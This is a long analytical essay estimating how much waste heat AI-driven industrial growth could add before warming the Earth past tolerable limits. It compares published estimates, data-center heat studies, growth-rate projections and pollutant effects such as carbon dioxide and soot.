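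Human physiology provides a firmer basis for their next threshold, 10 to 12 °C. Sweating stops cooling people when the air is too hot and humid. The usual measure of this is the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in wet cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, about the temperature of skin, even a healthy person resting in the shade overheats within hours. Such conditions are now very rare, but with 10 to 12 °C of global warming they would probably occur at times in most places where people live. Experiments on volunteers suggest that the body fails several degrees below 35 °C, so a 10 °C limit is generous. The limit applies to people and other mammals, but a holder made up of machines could keep running through such a heatwave with larger radiators.

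At about 42 °C of warming, with the average surface near 57 °C, Earth would start to lose its oceans. Large amounts of water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would split it and the hydrogen would escape to space. Researchers call this state a moist greenhouse. The simple formula gives 89 PW in the table as the added heat needed to reach it, which is almost certainly too high. A very humid atmosphere can send only about 300 watts per square metre to space, however hot the ground gets, because the vapour absorbs nearly everything the ground emits. Earth already emits about 240 watts per square metre. The remaining 60 correspond to about 30 PW of added heat, a third of the formula's figure.

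*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) defines a still higher threshold, the "Kelvin Limit", at which waste heat brings the surface to 373 kelvin, where water boils. The paper places it at roughly 22,000 times present energy demand, or about 440 PW. Its equation has the surface radiating straight to space, as if there were no greenhouse effect. Balbi and Lingam's formula, which allows for today's greenhouse effect, puts the limit at half that, about 220 PW. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) objects that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before the surface reached boiling. The heat needed to reach boiling is several hundred times the amount that would warm the planet by one degree, so this threshold is no use as a guide to how much industry is tolerable.

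All these ceilings cover warming from added heat alone. A limit on total warming would also have to include warming from greenhouse gases. Today's human forcing, held steady, would eventually cause about 2.4 °C of warming, so a total limit of 2 °C leaves no room for added heat. Each watt per square metre of greenhouse forcing that people removed would make room for about 0.5 PW of added heat. If a fusion-powered industry accepted such a limit, it would therefore have a strong reason to remove past carbon dioxide emissions from the air.

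### Earlier estimates

Writers have been estimating this limit for more than fifty years, usually by asking how long growth could continue. In 1969, Budyko estimated when added heat would become comparable to the energy coming from the sun. By the formula above, added heat equal to all the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the surface by about 54 °C even without feedbacks, so growth would reach any tolerable limit well before the date he gave.

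Von Hoerner, an astronomer, set an actual ceiling. One degree is about 0.3% of the Earth's absolute temperature. Radiation rises with the fourth power, so he multiplied by four and concluded that people could add at most 1.2% of incoming sunlight:

0.012 × 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts = 2.1 × 10¹⁵ watts

This was 317 times the energy use at the time and is about 105 times today's. He should have started from the sunlight that Earth absorbs rather than all the sunlight that arrives, since reflected light does not warm the planet. With that correction, his method gives about 1.5 PW, close to the 1.7 PW above. Feedbacks lower this figure, as they do every estimate of this kind.

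Robert Freitas, who works on the theory of molecular machines, proposed a lower figure in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999). He asked how many microscopic robots could operate on Earth at once and took 10¹⁵ watts as the most heat they could release. He chose this number by comparison, although people often repeat it as if he had calculated it. Human energy use was then about 10¹³ watts, and plants used about 10¹⁴. Climatologists had speculated that 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, around 1% of sunlight, might melt the polar ice caps. Freitas took half of that, called it "a fairly liberal estimate", and mentioned 10¹³ watts as a stricter alternative.

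Freitas's limit of 10¹⁵ watts is sounder than the derivation behind it. Spread over the Earth, that much heat is 1.96 watts per square metre, which would cause 0.6 °C of warming without feedbacks and about 1.7 °C with them. The limit is therefore reasonable if the aim is to keep warming a little under 2 °C.

Freitas then converted the heat ceiling into a quantity of robots. At 10 million watts per cubic metre, the world could run 100 million cubic metres of them, or about 100 million tonnes. Split among ten billion people, that is 10 kilograms of robots each, using 100 kilowatts. Energy use today is about 2.4 kilowatts per person. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Freitas also counted heat among the limits on how fast self-replicating machines could consume the living world.

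The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson revived the subject in 2008 with a projection that Balbi and Lingam summarise as about 10 °C of warming in 350 years. By their formula, that much warming corresponds to 18 PW of added heat. In coverage by Common Dreams (2009), Flanner agreed with Chaisson that waste heat would matter much more in the long term.

In his blog post *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), the physicist Thomas Murphy extended past growth in energy use far into the future to show that it could not continue, and he called his own assumptions "deeply flawed". In a later version, *Limits to economic growth* (2022), he calculated how hot the planet would have to be to radiate away all its heat if it had no greenhouse gases, then added a fixed 33 °C for their effect. By this method, the planet would reach the boiling point of water at roughly 260 PW of added heat. Murphy presented the result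 as an absurdity, and it is not a forecast or a safe limit.

His comparison with present climate change also contains a slip. He gives waste heat as 0.1 watts per square metre and says the planet's current energy imbalance, about 1 watt per square metre, is ten times as large. But his waste heat figure is averaged over the area of Earth's disc, while the imbalance is averaged over its whole surface, which is four times as large. With both averaged over the whole surface, the imbalance was closer to 40 times the waste heat of the year he used.

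### Cities, continents and industrial regions

A global ceiling averages added heat over the whole planet, but the heat enters the air where the machines stand. The world average is about 0.04 watts per square metre. Li and colleagues cite estimates of 1,590 for one small area of central Tokyo in winter and up to 6,000 over a single data center in Phoenix, Arizona, which is about six times the strength of the midday sun.

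Waste heat raises city temperatures surprisingly little. Li and colleagues describe how a writer named Eaton estimated London's waste heat in 1878, mostly from the city's coal consumption. He calculated that people released about 12 watts per square metre, enough to warm the air by 1.2 °C an hour. At that rate, London would have become nearly 30 °C warmer than the countryside in a day, but it didn't because the heat was leaving almost as fast as people released it.

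Li and colleagues express this with a simple model of the air between buildings. The warming per watt per square metre is 1/λ, where λ measures how much faster the air loses heat for each degree it warms:

λ = ρ c_p (C_ha + C_hs)

Here ρ is the density of air, about 1 kilogram per cubic metre, and c_p is its heat capacity, about 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree. The two C terms describe how readily the street air exchanges heat with the air above and with walls and ground, and they typically add up to about 0.1 metres per second. That makes λ about 100, so each watt per square metre warms the street air by 0.01 °C. Eaton's 12 watts per square metre would have warmed London by roughly 0.1 °C. The effect is larger on still nights and in winter, when less air mixes in from above. It also grows in hot weather if the warmth leads people to run more air conditioning, which releases more heat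 outdoors.

An extra watt per square metre over the entire planet eventually causes about 0.76 °C of warming, roughly 75 times as much as the same increase causes in a city. This is because a city can lose heat to the surrounding air, while the planet can lose it only to space. Measurements in cities therefore don't show that global waste heat would be harmless.

Effects between these two scales matter most for industry that is large but concentrated. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, describe one of the first attempts to simulate them with a global climate model and realistic data. They distributed each country's energy use by population, added rough daily and seasonal cycles, and put all the heat into the model's lowest layer of air. For 2005, the global average was only 0.028 watts per square metre, but it was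 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page about the same data, puts these regional figures at up to 40% of the local forcing from carbon dioxide. The figure for the Netherlands was 4.2 watts per square metre, more than the global average forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases today.

The model showed no clear continent-scale warming at the heat levels for 2005 or 2040. In the 2100 scenario, heat averaged 0.19 watts per square metre worldwide, or about 97 TW, which is a sixth of the 1 °C ceiling. Continents warmed by 0.4 to 0.9 °C, about three to six times the roughly 0.14 °C that the conversion above gives for the world as a whole. Smaller areas warmed in the model even at 2005 levels wherever the heat exceeded 3 watts per square metre, and the mixed layer of air near the ground grew deeper there.

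These results come from a 2009 model, and its map of energy use may not fit AI-run industry well. Flanner and colleagues assumed that people use energy close to where they live, but automated factories need no workers nearby and could be built in deserts or at sea. Later simulations suggested that heat from cities might shift large-scale winds enough to explain some of the extra winter warming in northern Asia and North America. Li and colleagues still count heat from human activity among the least certain parts of a city's energy balance.

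If holders released the full 0.6 PW of the 1 °C ceiling within a heavily industrial region the size of the Sahara, the heat there would average about 65 watts per square metre, more than a quarter of the sunlight that an average part of the Earth absorbs. In the simulations of Sahara solar farms, the desert warmed six to nine times as much as the world did. At the same ratio, the industrial region would warm by 6 to 9 °C while the global average rose by 1 °C. The ratio might well be different for reactors, since the solar simulations included new vegetation and excluded the heat from using the electricity. But a global ceiling that looks safe would still permit severe warming near the machines.

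The company's neighbours would then have a complaint long before the farmer on another continent, and theirs would be easier to prove, because the warming would be strong and close to its source. The company could reduce this local warming by spreading its reactors over a wider area or by pumping the heat into the sea. Either would help the neighbours but do almost nothing for the farmer, because the total number of watts would be the same.

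## How soon AI-run industry could reach the limit

The 1 °C ceiling is about 600 TW of added heat, thirty times what humanity's whole energy supply now releases. AI accounts for a very small part of that supply. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (0.055 TW). World electricity consumption that year was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centers used 1.7% of it. They used about 0.3% of all energy, including fuel for heating and transport.

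If coal and nuclear plants supplied all the electricity data centers use, releasing 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity, data centers would add 165 gigawatts of heat and eventually warm the planet by about 0.00025 °C. The largest AI sites each draw roughly a gigawatt, or one twenty-thousandth of world energy use.

Data centers are growing quickly, though. They used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50% more, while total electricity use rose by 3%. The IEA projects that data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Even with that growth of 14% a year, they would use only around half a percent of all energy.

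### Warming measured around data centers

A widely reported study from March 2026, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), seemed to show that data centers already heat their surroundings a great deal. It used satellite readings of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024 to compare each site before and after its data center began operating, and found that the surface was about 2 °C warmer afterwards on average. Fortune (2026) reports that the study covered more than 6,000 data centers, that the rise reached 9 °C in extreme cases, and that the effect extended about 10 kilometres from the sites, over areas where up to 343 million people live.

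A satellite measures the temperature of the surfaces below it, which near a data center include roofs and asphalt. The writer Andy Masley argues that this explains nearly the whole result. Each pixel in the sharper version of the satellite data covers a square 500 metres on a side. On a sunny day, roofs and paving are at least 20 °C hotter than grass, so new construction on a tenth of the pixel raises its average by 2 °C, even if the remaining grass stays as cool as before. Construction on 45% of the pixel gives the extreme figure of 9 °C, and a warehouse would have the same effect as a data center. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) argues that such readings are a poor measure of the heat people experience.

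Masley also calculates how much the waste heat could warm the ground. A large data center drawing 100 megawatts releases 12.5 watts per square metre when its heat is spread over a circle 1.6 kilometres in radius. Ground in a light breeze sheds at least 10 more watts per square metre for each degree it warms. Even if all the heat went into the ground, the ground would warm by at most 1.25 °C, less than the 1.5 °C that the study reports at that distance. In practice, most of the heat rises and blows away. Masley assumes that 2–5% reaches the ground and calculates a warming of 0.02 to 0.05 °C. The rule for city air in the previous section, 0.01 °C per watt per square metre, gives about 0.1 °C of air warming. Most of the sites in the study are also much smaller, at 10 to 20 megawatts according to the Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-center operators.

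Neither explanation fits the timing of the temperature jump, which comes around the month when a data center opens. Construction takes a year or more. Masley first suggested that builders finish roofs and car parks last, but he withdrew part of this after people who knew more about construction objected, and he now calls the jump a mystery. Waste heat doesn't explain the timing any better, because operators install and switch on servers over months or years, as the Uptime Institute also points out. Errors in the opening dates might play a part. Comparing data centers with warehouses of the same size and age would probably settle most of the dispute.

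The Uptime Institute accepts that people living very close to a data center may feel the heat from its cooling equipment, and that this will become more common as sites grow. Residents of Slough, a town west of London with many data centers, complained of hot spots above 36 °C during a heatwave in June 2026. Solving these local problems would not reduce the heat added to the planet.

### Machines that build machines

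Data centers growing at 14% a year would take decades to become large on a planetary scale. An industrial explosion could get there much sooner because it would remove the need for human labor. That need now keeps physical production from growing quickly, because a company that buys more machine tools must also find people to run them. If AI could direct robots well enough to do all physical work, factories could make the robots that run them, and much of their output could go into building more factories.

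Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages through which AI could speed up industrial growth. AI first directs human workers through phones and sensors, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually very small machines take over production, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

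Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of the second stage in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, it would take roughly two years to produce as much capital as it uses, though better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second considers a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night at twice the pace of an average worker. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year at American manual wages, so it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is for a robot made in an existing factory, and building new factories quickly is expensive, so they lengthen this estimate to about a year too.

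Their central guess is a year, but their appendix ends more cautiously with "on the order of a few years". The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each gone through periods of doubling about every two years. They expect growth to speed up with experience, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The shortest possible doubling time might be days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

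Forethought's calculation assumes that energy supply would limit the number of robots, and it caps their power use at 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, or 10 PW. Heat would become a problem far earlier, because 10 PW is about eight times what the 1 °C ceiling allows, even if each watt of electricity adds only half a watt of heat.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses better data. Governments publish input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, and companion tables that record the machines and buildings each industry holds. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. Binder adds the robots and chips needed to replace workers, then applies John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Binder finds that the economy could double in about a year without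 new technology. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

In more technical work, he expresses the limit as a growth rate. An industry that takes T years to produce everything needed to replace itself can't grow faster than 1/T a year. For a whole economy using present-day methods, with factories running almost continuously and no construction delays, the maximum is 1.15 a year, a doubling time of 7 months. If the economy runs on solar electricity, the maximum falls to 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months, because a solar grid takes 1.6 years to make up for the inputs used to build it.

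He then asks how much faster a solar grid could grow if engineers designed it to double quickly. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. An industry that doubles every few months doesn't need panels that last that long. He proposes a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out over the ground and staple down. It contains two light-absorbing layers, each half a micrometre thick, and only has to last a year. With iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power line, the system generates the energy used to make it in about 10 days. Including the factories that make it and the delays, it could double in about 16 days. If those factories needed as much capital as today's, doubling would take about a month.

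This is a maximum for the energy sector alone. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than plastic film and might slow the growth of everything else. Some parts of the design are also unproven, including a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. But Binder's design removes one reason to be confident that heat can't grow quickly, because it suggests that energy systems don't inevitably take years to repay the energy used to build them.

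### Solar film on all the world's land

The film would produce about 40 watts of electricity per square metre. Covering all 149 million square kilometres of land with it would produce 6 PW, or 300 times present energy use. But the film and its grid would need over 5 billion tonnes of copper, about three and a half times the amount geologists have identified, and known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 TW. Substitutes may exist for most of these materials, so the effect of 6 PW of solar power on the climate is still worth working out.

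Land reflects roughly 20% of the sunlight that reaches it. Suppose the film reflects 5%. With 200 watts per square metre of sunlight at ground level, the added heat is:

(0.20 − 0.05) × 200 = 30 watts per square metre of land

30 × 0.29 = 8.7 watts per square metre of the whole Earth, since land is 29% of the surface

Even without the film, clouds and air would have kept some of the light reflected by the ground from escaping to space. If they stopped 40% of it, the film adds 5.2 watts per square metre, or 2.7 PW. Earth's albedo falls from 0.30 to about 0.285, and the planet eventually warms by about 4 °C. Besides climate sensitivity, the main uncertainty is how much the ground's reflectivity changes. A drop of 0.10 gives 2.6 °C of warming, and a drop of 0.20 gives 5.3 °C.

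The film would produce less heat than other large power sources. It adds about 0.45 watts of heat per watt of electricity, while fission plants generating 6 PW of electricity would add 18 PW of heat, enough for 10 °C of warming even without feedbacks. But the film's 4 °C of warming is still far over the ceiling, and covering a little less than a quarter of the land with film would be enough to reach 1 °C.

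The estimate leaves out water and plants. Vegetation cools the ground by evaporating water, some of which returns as cloud and rain, and a plastic sheet would stop this. Clearing the forests would also release their carbon. Nobody could grow food under the sheet, so solar-powered industry would cause conflict over land long before heat became the main problem. Reactors need little land, so their heat could become dangerous while most of the land was still free.

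### What could slow the growth

These calculations give physically possible speeds. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, likes Binder's article but thinks it provides very little evidence about how likely an industrial explosion is. Several things could prevent one, or stop it before heat became a problem.

Shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and advanced chips are already slowing data center construction, according to the IEA, which expects memory chips to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. Technology companies can no longer pay for all their data centers themselves, so construction would also slow if investors lost confidence. Shortages like these usually delay growth without ending it. The IEA concludes that very fast growth before 2030 has become less likely, but that growth could speed up afterwards as suppliers expand.

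Work that machines can't do would be a more lasting obstacle. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of interdependent tasks, in which the slowest to improve, the "weak links", limit total output. For example, if only people could inspect boilers, a factory with a million robots would still have to wait for them. In the model, productivity growth falls sharply if no more tasks are automated, even if machines keep improving at the tasks they already do.

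Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold, because the workers freed from the other nineteen could all do the remaining one. He thinks somebody would have automated that task by then. The reply is reasonable, but if a twentieth of the work stayed human for good, energy use might stay below the 1 °C ceiling. If energy use rose in proportion to production, it would reach 400 TW, two thirds of the ceiling. If the human share fell to a fiftieth, energy use would go well past the ceiling.

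Ordinary demand might also stop growing before industry reaches the ceiling. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At today's energy use per unit of output, ten times today's output would use 200 TW, a third of the 600 TW ceiling. Industry would probably reach the ceiling only if its owners wanted something besides ordinary consumption, such as weapons, enormous amounts of computing, or more industry than their rivals. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output for competitive reasons, and an arms race has no natural stopping point. Demand is therefore more likely to limit growth in a peaceful consumer economy than in one where several owners fear each other.

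Governments could forbid the growth, but Binder doubts that they would succeed, because an automated economy could start almost anywhere and any country that allowed it would become much richer and stronger than those that didn't. This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a weaker one against a ban by many, particularly for heat, because an industry using hundreds of terawatts would be very easy to find. A treaty would still need powerful states willing to enforce it while they still could.

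Finally, output might grow without much more energy. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but electricity use at AI data centers still rose by half in 2025 because people ran far more tasks and more demanding ones. It also estimates that economic growth caused by AI would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% by 2035, since most of the growth would be in services in rich countries. Known uses of AI to save energy could offset about 3% of final energy consumption by then.

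The IEA's estimate is a sensible guide to an economy in which AI makes office workers more productive, but it doesn't cover robots building factories. The fastest-growing economy in Binder's calculations consists mainly of machinery, materials and energy, which need a lot of power for each unit of output. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, so efficiency improvements could at most halve their energy use. If output doubles annually, that would delay the limit by only a year.

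The sceptics' case is strongest for the next decade, when shortages and the small number of robots would hold growth back even if the AI were ready. It is weaker once robots do nearly all physical work, because staying below the limit would then depend mostly on what the owners wanted.

### Years to the ceiling

If an industry now releases E watts of added heat and grows by a fraction g each year, the time until it reaches a ceiling C is:

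t = ln(C/E) ÷ ln(1 + g)

The table assumes a ceiling of 600 TW and one watt of added heat for every watt of energy used. The first row shows growth in the whole world's energy use. Each of the other rows shows growth in only one part of it and leaves out the heat from the rest.

| What grows | Heat now | At 2% a year | At 15% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use | 20 TW | 172 years | 24 years | 4.9 years |
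| One holder with 1% of it | 0.2 TW | 404 years | 57 years | 11.6 years |
| All data centers | 0.055 TW | 469 years | 66 years | 13.4 years |

Energy use has grown by about 2% a year over the past six decades, and at that rate waste heat would not become a problem until the 22nd century. If energy use doubled every year instead, starting small would make little difference. An actor starting with 1% of the world's energy use would reach the heat limit less than seven years later than the whole world would. If its growth rate also doubled after every three doublings in size, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, it would reach the limit less than six years after it started.

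Uncertainty about the climate also affects the date less when growth is fast. A ceiling of 0.4 PW would be reached 46 years sooner than one of 1.0 PW at 2% annual growth, but only 16 months sooner with annual doubling. Better climate models would be valuable for deciding how much heat to allow, but if growth is fast, learning that the ceiling is higher would add little time.

The fast-growth columns underestimate how long the world as a whole would take, because growth could not start at full speed. Binder expects electricity generation to take four years to double after AI becomes able to do all human work and two more to double again, rising from 3.5 TW to 14 TW in six years. Fission plants reach the ceiling at about 200 TW of electricity, and solar panels that add half a watt of heat per watt of electricity reach it at about 1,200 TW. If generation then doubles every one to two years,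 reaching the ceiling takes 10 to 14 years in total with fission and 12 to 19 with solar. Any of the obstacles above could slow or stop this growth.

Temperature measurements would give little warning. If the holder's heat output doubled every year, it would grow from 60 TW, enough for an eventual 0.1 °C of warming, to the 1 °C ceiling in a little over three years. The ocean would also delay the warming. If the heat mixed into roughly the top 70 metres of water, the planet would have warmed by only about 0.2 °C when the industry crossed the ceiling, because most of the heat would be so recent. Anyone who wanted to enforce a limit would therefore have to count power plants instead of waiting for the temperature to rise. An owner who shut the machines down on reaching the ceiling would still avoid most of the remaining warming.

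### Two countdowns published in 2026

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They start from 633 exajoules a year, which is nearly all the energy humanity uses, and let it grow continuously at 15% a year:

t = k ÷ r = 10 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 67 years

Here r is the growth rate, and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use must grow before the surface boils. If k is 10, energy use must grow about 22,000-fold.

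The 15% is the recent growth rate of data centers, which use 0.3% of the energy in the starting figure. Nothing suggests that energy use by cars, steel mills and home heating is growing at that rate. If only data centers grow at 15%, starting from their current 55 gigawatts, their energy use has to grow by a further factor of 360. This raises k to 15.9, and boiling takes 106 years. The paper's simulation uses 15% growth for AI and 2% for everything else, so it doesn't support the 67-year estimate either. The simulation also keeps energy use growing until fusion fuel runs out around 2200, about seventy years after data centers growing at 15% would have brought the surface to boiling.

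The formula also mixes two kinds of temperature. It starts from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, and ends at 373 kelvin at the surface. Starting from the present surface temperature of 288 kelvin lowers k to 9.3 and shortens the time from 67 years to 62, or from 106 to 101 if data centers grow from their own base. The mistake makes little difference because exponential growth at this rate takes less than five years to double.

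On the same assumptions of continuous growth, the 1 °C ceiling would come much sooner than boiling, in 23 years for all human energy use and 62 years for data centers alone. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that no fixed limit is far away at 15% annual growth. Nachtrieb and Smith list several reasons that growth might not last, including higher electricity prices if supply falls behind.

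The other countdown is much shorter. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, give the world 6.5 years before the accumulation of heat crosses a critical threshold. They take this to be 1.5 °C of warming, which they put 0.3 °C away, and multiply by the heat needed to warm the climate by one degree:

0.3 °C × 4.76 × 10²³ joules per °C ≈ 1.42 × 10²³ joules

The paper then divides by the heat the planet gains each year, which is 2.19 × 10²² joules at an energy imbalance of 1.36 watts per square metre. The result is 6.5 years.

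The arithmetic is right, but the result is the time greenhouse warming would take to fill the buffer. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance and that heat from AI is now a minor factor. Yet they describe the imbalance as "un-emitted waste heat", and their equation for it includes only waste heat from people and from AI. Direct heat from all human energy use is 0.04 watts per square metre, about 3% of the imbalance. At that rate, it would take over 200 years to fill the same buffer. Heat from the electricity used by data centers would take about 80,000 years.

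Even those figures are too short, because they assume that the planet stores every joule. A warmer planet radiates more heat, so warming from today's energy use would level off at about 0.03 °C and never reach 0.3 °C. A ceiling on heat therefore has to be a limit on watts. A cumulative limit works fairly well for carbon dioxide emissions, but a limit on total joules would be misleading.

Zhu and Zhu also describe a path of unrestrained AI growth that shortens the countdown to between four and five years. AI would have to add an average of roughly 200 to 430 TW of heat over that period, starting immediately. The lower figure is ten times the power humanity uses now and more than 3,000 times what data centers use. The world may well pass 1.5 °C within several years, since human-caused warming had already reached 1.37 °C in 2025, but shutting down every data center tomorrow would barely change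 the date.

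## Damage through gases, particles and the oceans

The 600 TW ceiling is based only on heat. An industry of that size would also release gases and dust, draw heavily on rivers and dig up large amounts of rock, and people have already exceeded most of the global limits that scientists have proposed for such pressures. A fast-growing industry would therefore probably reach another limit before it reached the one on heat. How much of the other damage reaches the farmer on another continent depends on what the company releases.

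### How far a pollutant spreads

A pollutant's residence time is the average time it stays in the air or water before rain, sunlight or a chemical reaction removes it. The mixing time is how long winds or currents take to spread it throughout that air or water. If the residence time is much shorter than the mixing time, the pollutant mostly harms the region around its source. If it is much longer, the pollutant spreads almost evenly, and a farm is exposed to about the same concentration wherever the factories that emit it are built.

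Air mixes quickly. According to teaching material from the University of Mainz (2019), air takes a few weeks to circle the globe at one latitude, two to six months to mix through a hemisphere, and about a year to mix between hemispheres. Exchange with the stratosphere, the layer that starts 10 to 15 kilometres up, takes one to three years. In *Regional and Global Transport and Distribution of Trace Species*, Levy simulated a gas that nothing removes, released for ten days from a belt around the northern mid-latitudes. After three months it had spread through the northern hemisphere but had hardly crossed the equator. After a year it was in both hemispheres, though still more concentrated in the north.

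Gases that last longer in the atmosphere tend to be spread more evenly between the hemispheres. Carbon monoxide lasts about three months, and Levy's figures put its concentration three to five times higher in ordinary northern air than in very clean southern air. Methane lasts around a decade, and its concentration differs by about 10% between the hemispheres. Nitrous oxide lasts about a century, and the difference is 0.3%.

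Residence time also determines how much of a pollutant builds up. If a source emits E tonnes a year and the residence time is τ years, the amount in the air eventually levels off at

M = E × τ

If a substance lasts a week in the air, emitting a million tonnes of it a year never builds up more than about 20,000 tonnes, and the air clears within weeks of the source shutting down. At the same rate, a gas that lasts 50,000 years accumulates. The lifetimes of methane and the gases below it in this table come from *Why We Know It’s Fossil Fuels*, which takes them from the IPCC.

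| Pollutant | Time in the air | Where the harm falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | hours to a few days | the surrounding region |
| Soot | about a week | the region and places downwind |
| Methane | 11.8 years | everywhere |
| Nitrous oxide | 109 years | everywhere |
| Sulphur hexafluoride | 3,200 years | everywhere |
| Carbon tetrafluoride | 50,000 years | everywhere |
| Carbon dioxide | centuries, with no single figure | everywhere |

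### Nitrogen oxides and soot

A hot enough flame makes nitrogen oxides out of ordinary air, so even a plant burning pure hydrogen produces them. In sunlight they help form ground-level ozone, which damages lungs and crops, and they later turn into nitric acid and fine particles. Rain easily washes out the acid. In Levy's simulation of nitrogen pollution from fossil fuels, very little crossed the equator, because air moving between the hemispheres has to rise through heavy tropical rain.

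Short-lived pollution can travel a long way in the right weather. When Levy simulated the spread of North American emissions using winds averaged over the whole winter, none reached the Arctic. With realistic winds that changed from day to day, a significant amount did, because storms lifted it above the lowest layer of air and the polar winter was too dry to wash it out. Soot lasts long enough to make similar journeys, and when it lands on snow, it darkens the surface and speeds up melting.

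Coal smoke also contains sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming from carbon dioxide. If a coal-powered industry shut down, this cooling would disappear within weeks, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air.

Filters and catalysts can remove most of these pollutants at the chimney, but no device can do the same for waste heat. A neighbour can also measure the pollutants and usually trace them to a particular plant, so an ordinary government has a fair chance of controlling them.

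### A year of 100 TW from gas or coal

Carbon dioxide is the opposite case. Oceans and plants take up about half of what people emit, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries, and some stays for many thousands of years.

Suppose an industry burns fuel at a rate of 100 TW for one year. That is five times humanity's present energy use and a sixth of the 1 °C heat ceiling. The fuel contains

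10¹⁴ watts × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 3.16 × 10²¹ joules = 3.16 × 10¹² gigajoules

An industry using 100 TW for a year would emit roughly 177 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if it burned natural gas, which releases about 56 kilograms per gigajoule, or 300 billion tonnes if it burned coal, which releases about 95. People now emit about 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels. The IPCC's latest full assessment estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. That year's emissions would therefore cause about 0.08 °C of warming from gas or 0.14 °C from coal, and the warming would last for centuries.

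Both fuels release the same direct heat, 0.2 watts per square metre while the plants run. If all of it went into the top 70 metres of the ocean, the planet would be about 0.03 °C warmer at the end of the year, and most of that warming would fade within a decade or so. If the plants kept running, the direct heat would never cause more than about 0.15 °C of warming, but the carbon dioxide would add another 0.08 or 0.14 °C every year, depending on the fuel.

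On these figures, the carbon dioxide overtakes the direct heat after about five months for coal and eight for gas, somewhat later than Zhang and Caldeira found. This may be partly because each extra tonne traps less heat when the air already contains more carbon dioxide.

Whether an industry running on fossil fuel meets its carbon limit long before its heat limit depends on how fast it grows. The next table gives the number of years until an industry that starts at 20 TW, all from one fuel, has committed the world to a further 1 °C of warming.

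| Growth in energy use | Carbon dioxide from coal | Carbon dioxide from gas | Heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 28 years | 41 years | 172 years |
| 15% a year | 13 years | 16 years | 24 years |
| Doubling every year | 4.7 years | 5.5 years | 4.9 years |

Warming from carbon dioxide depends on all the fuel burned so far, while warming from waste heat depends on the current rate of burning. When an industry doubles every year, most of its burning is recent, so the total is small compared with the rate. Above about 60% growth a year, an industry running on gas would reach the heat ceiling before the carbon limit. The carbon limit would still be more serious, because the carbon dioxide would outlast the industry. If the industry kept doubling every year, it would emit enough carbon dioxide for a second degree of warming within about another year.

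An owner who wants to grow quickly might well choose fossil fuel, which by Binder's estimates would let an economy double much faster than today's solar panels would. His solar film would remove that advantage if it works. Such an industry probably wouldn't run out of fuel before it did serious damage. *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) concludes that the ground holds more than enough fossil fuel to sustain a forcing of 9 watts per square metre for centuries, and that burning all of it would leave the planet "practically uninhabitable".

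### What AI companies emit now

Current emissions are tiny by comparison. Google reported 11.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2024, 51% more than in 2019. Amazon reported about 68 million tonnes, much of it from deliveries and buildings that have little to do with AI. Microsoft's emissions were about 23% above their 2020 level. Companies reduce these totals by counting the clean electricity they buy under contract, so the totals can be much lower than the emissions from generating the electricity their data centers use. Google's reported emissions from data center energy, for example, fell by 12% in 2024 while its electricity use rose by 27%. At the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne of carbon dioxide, Google's whole 2024 total would warm the planet by about five millionths of a degree.

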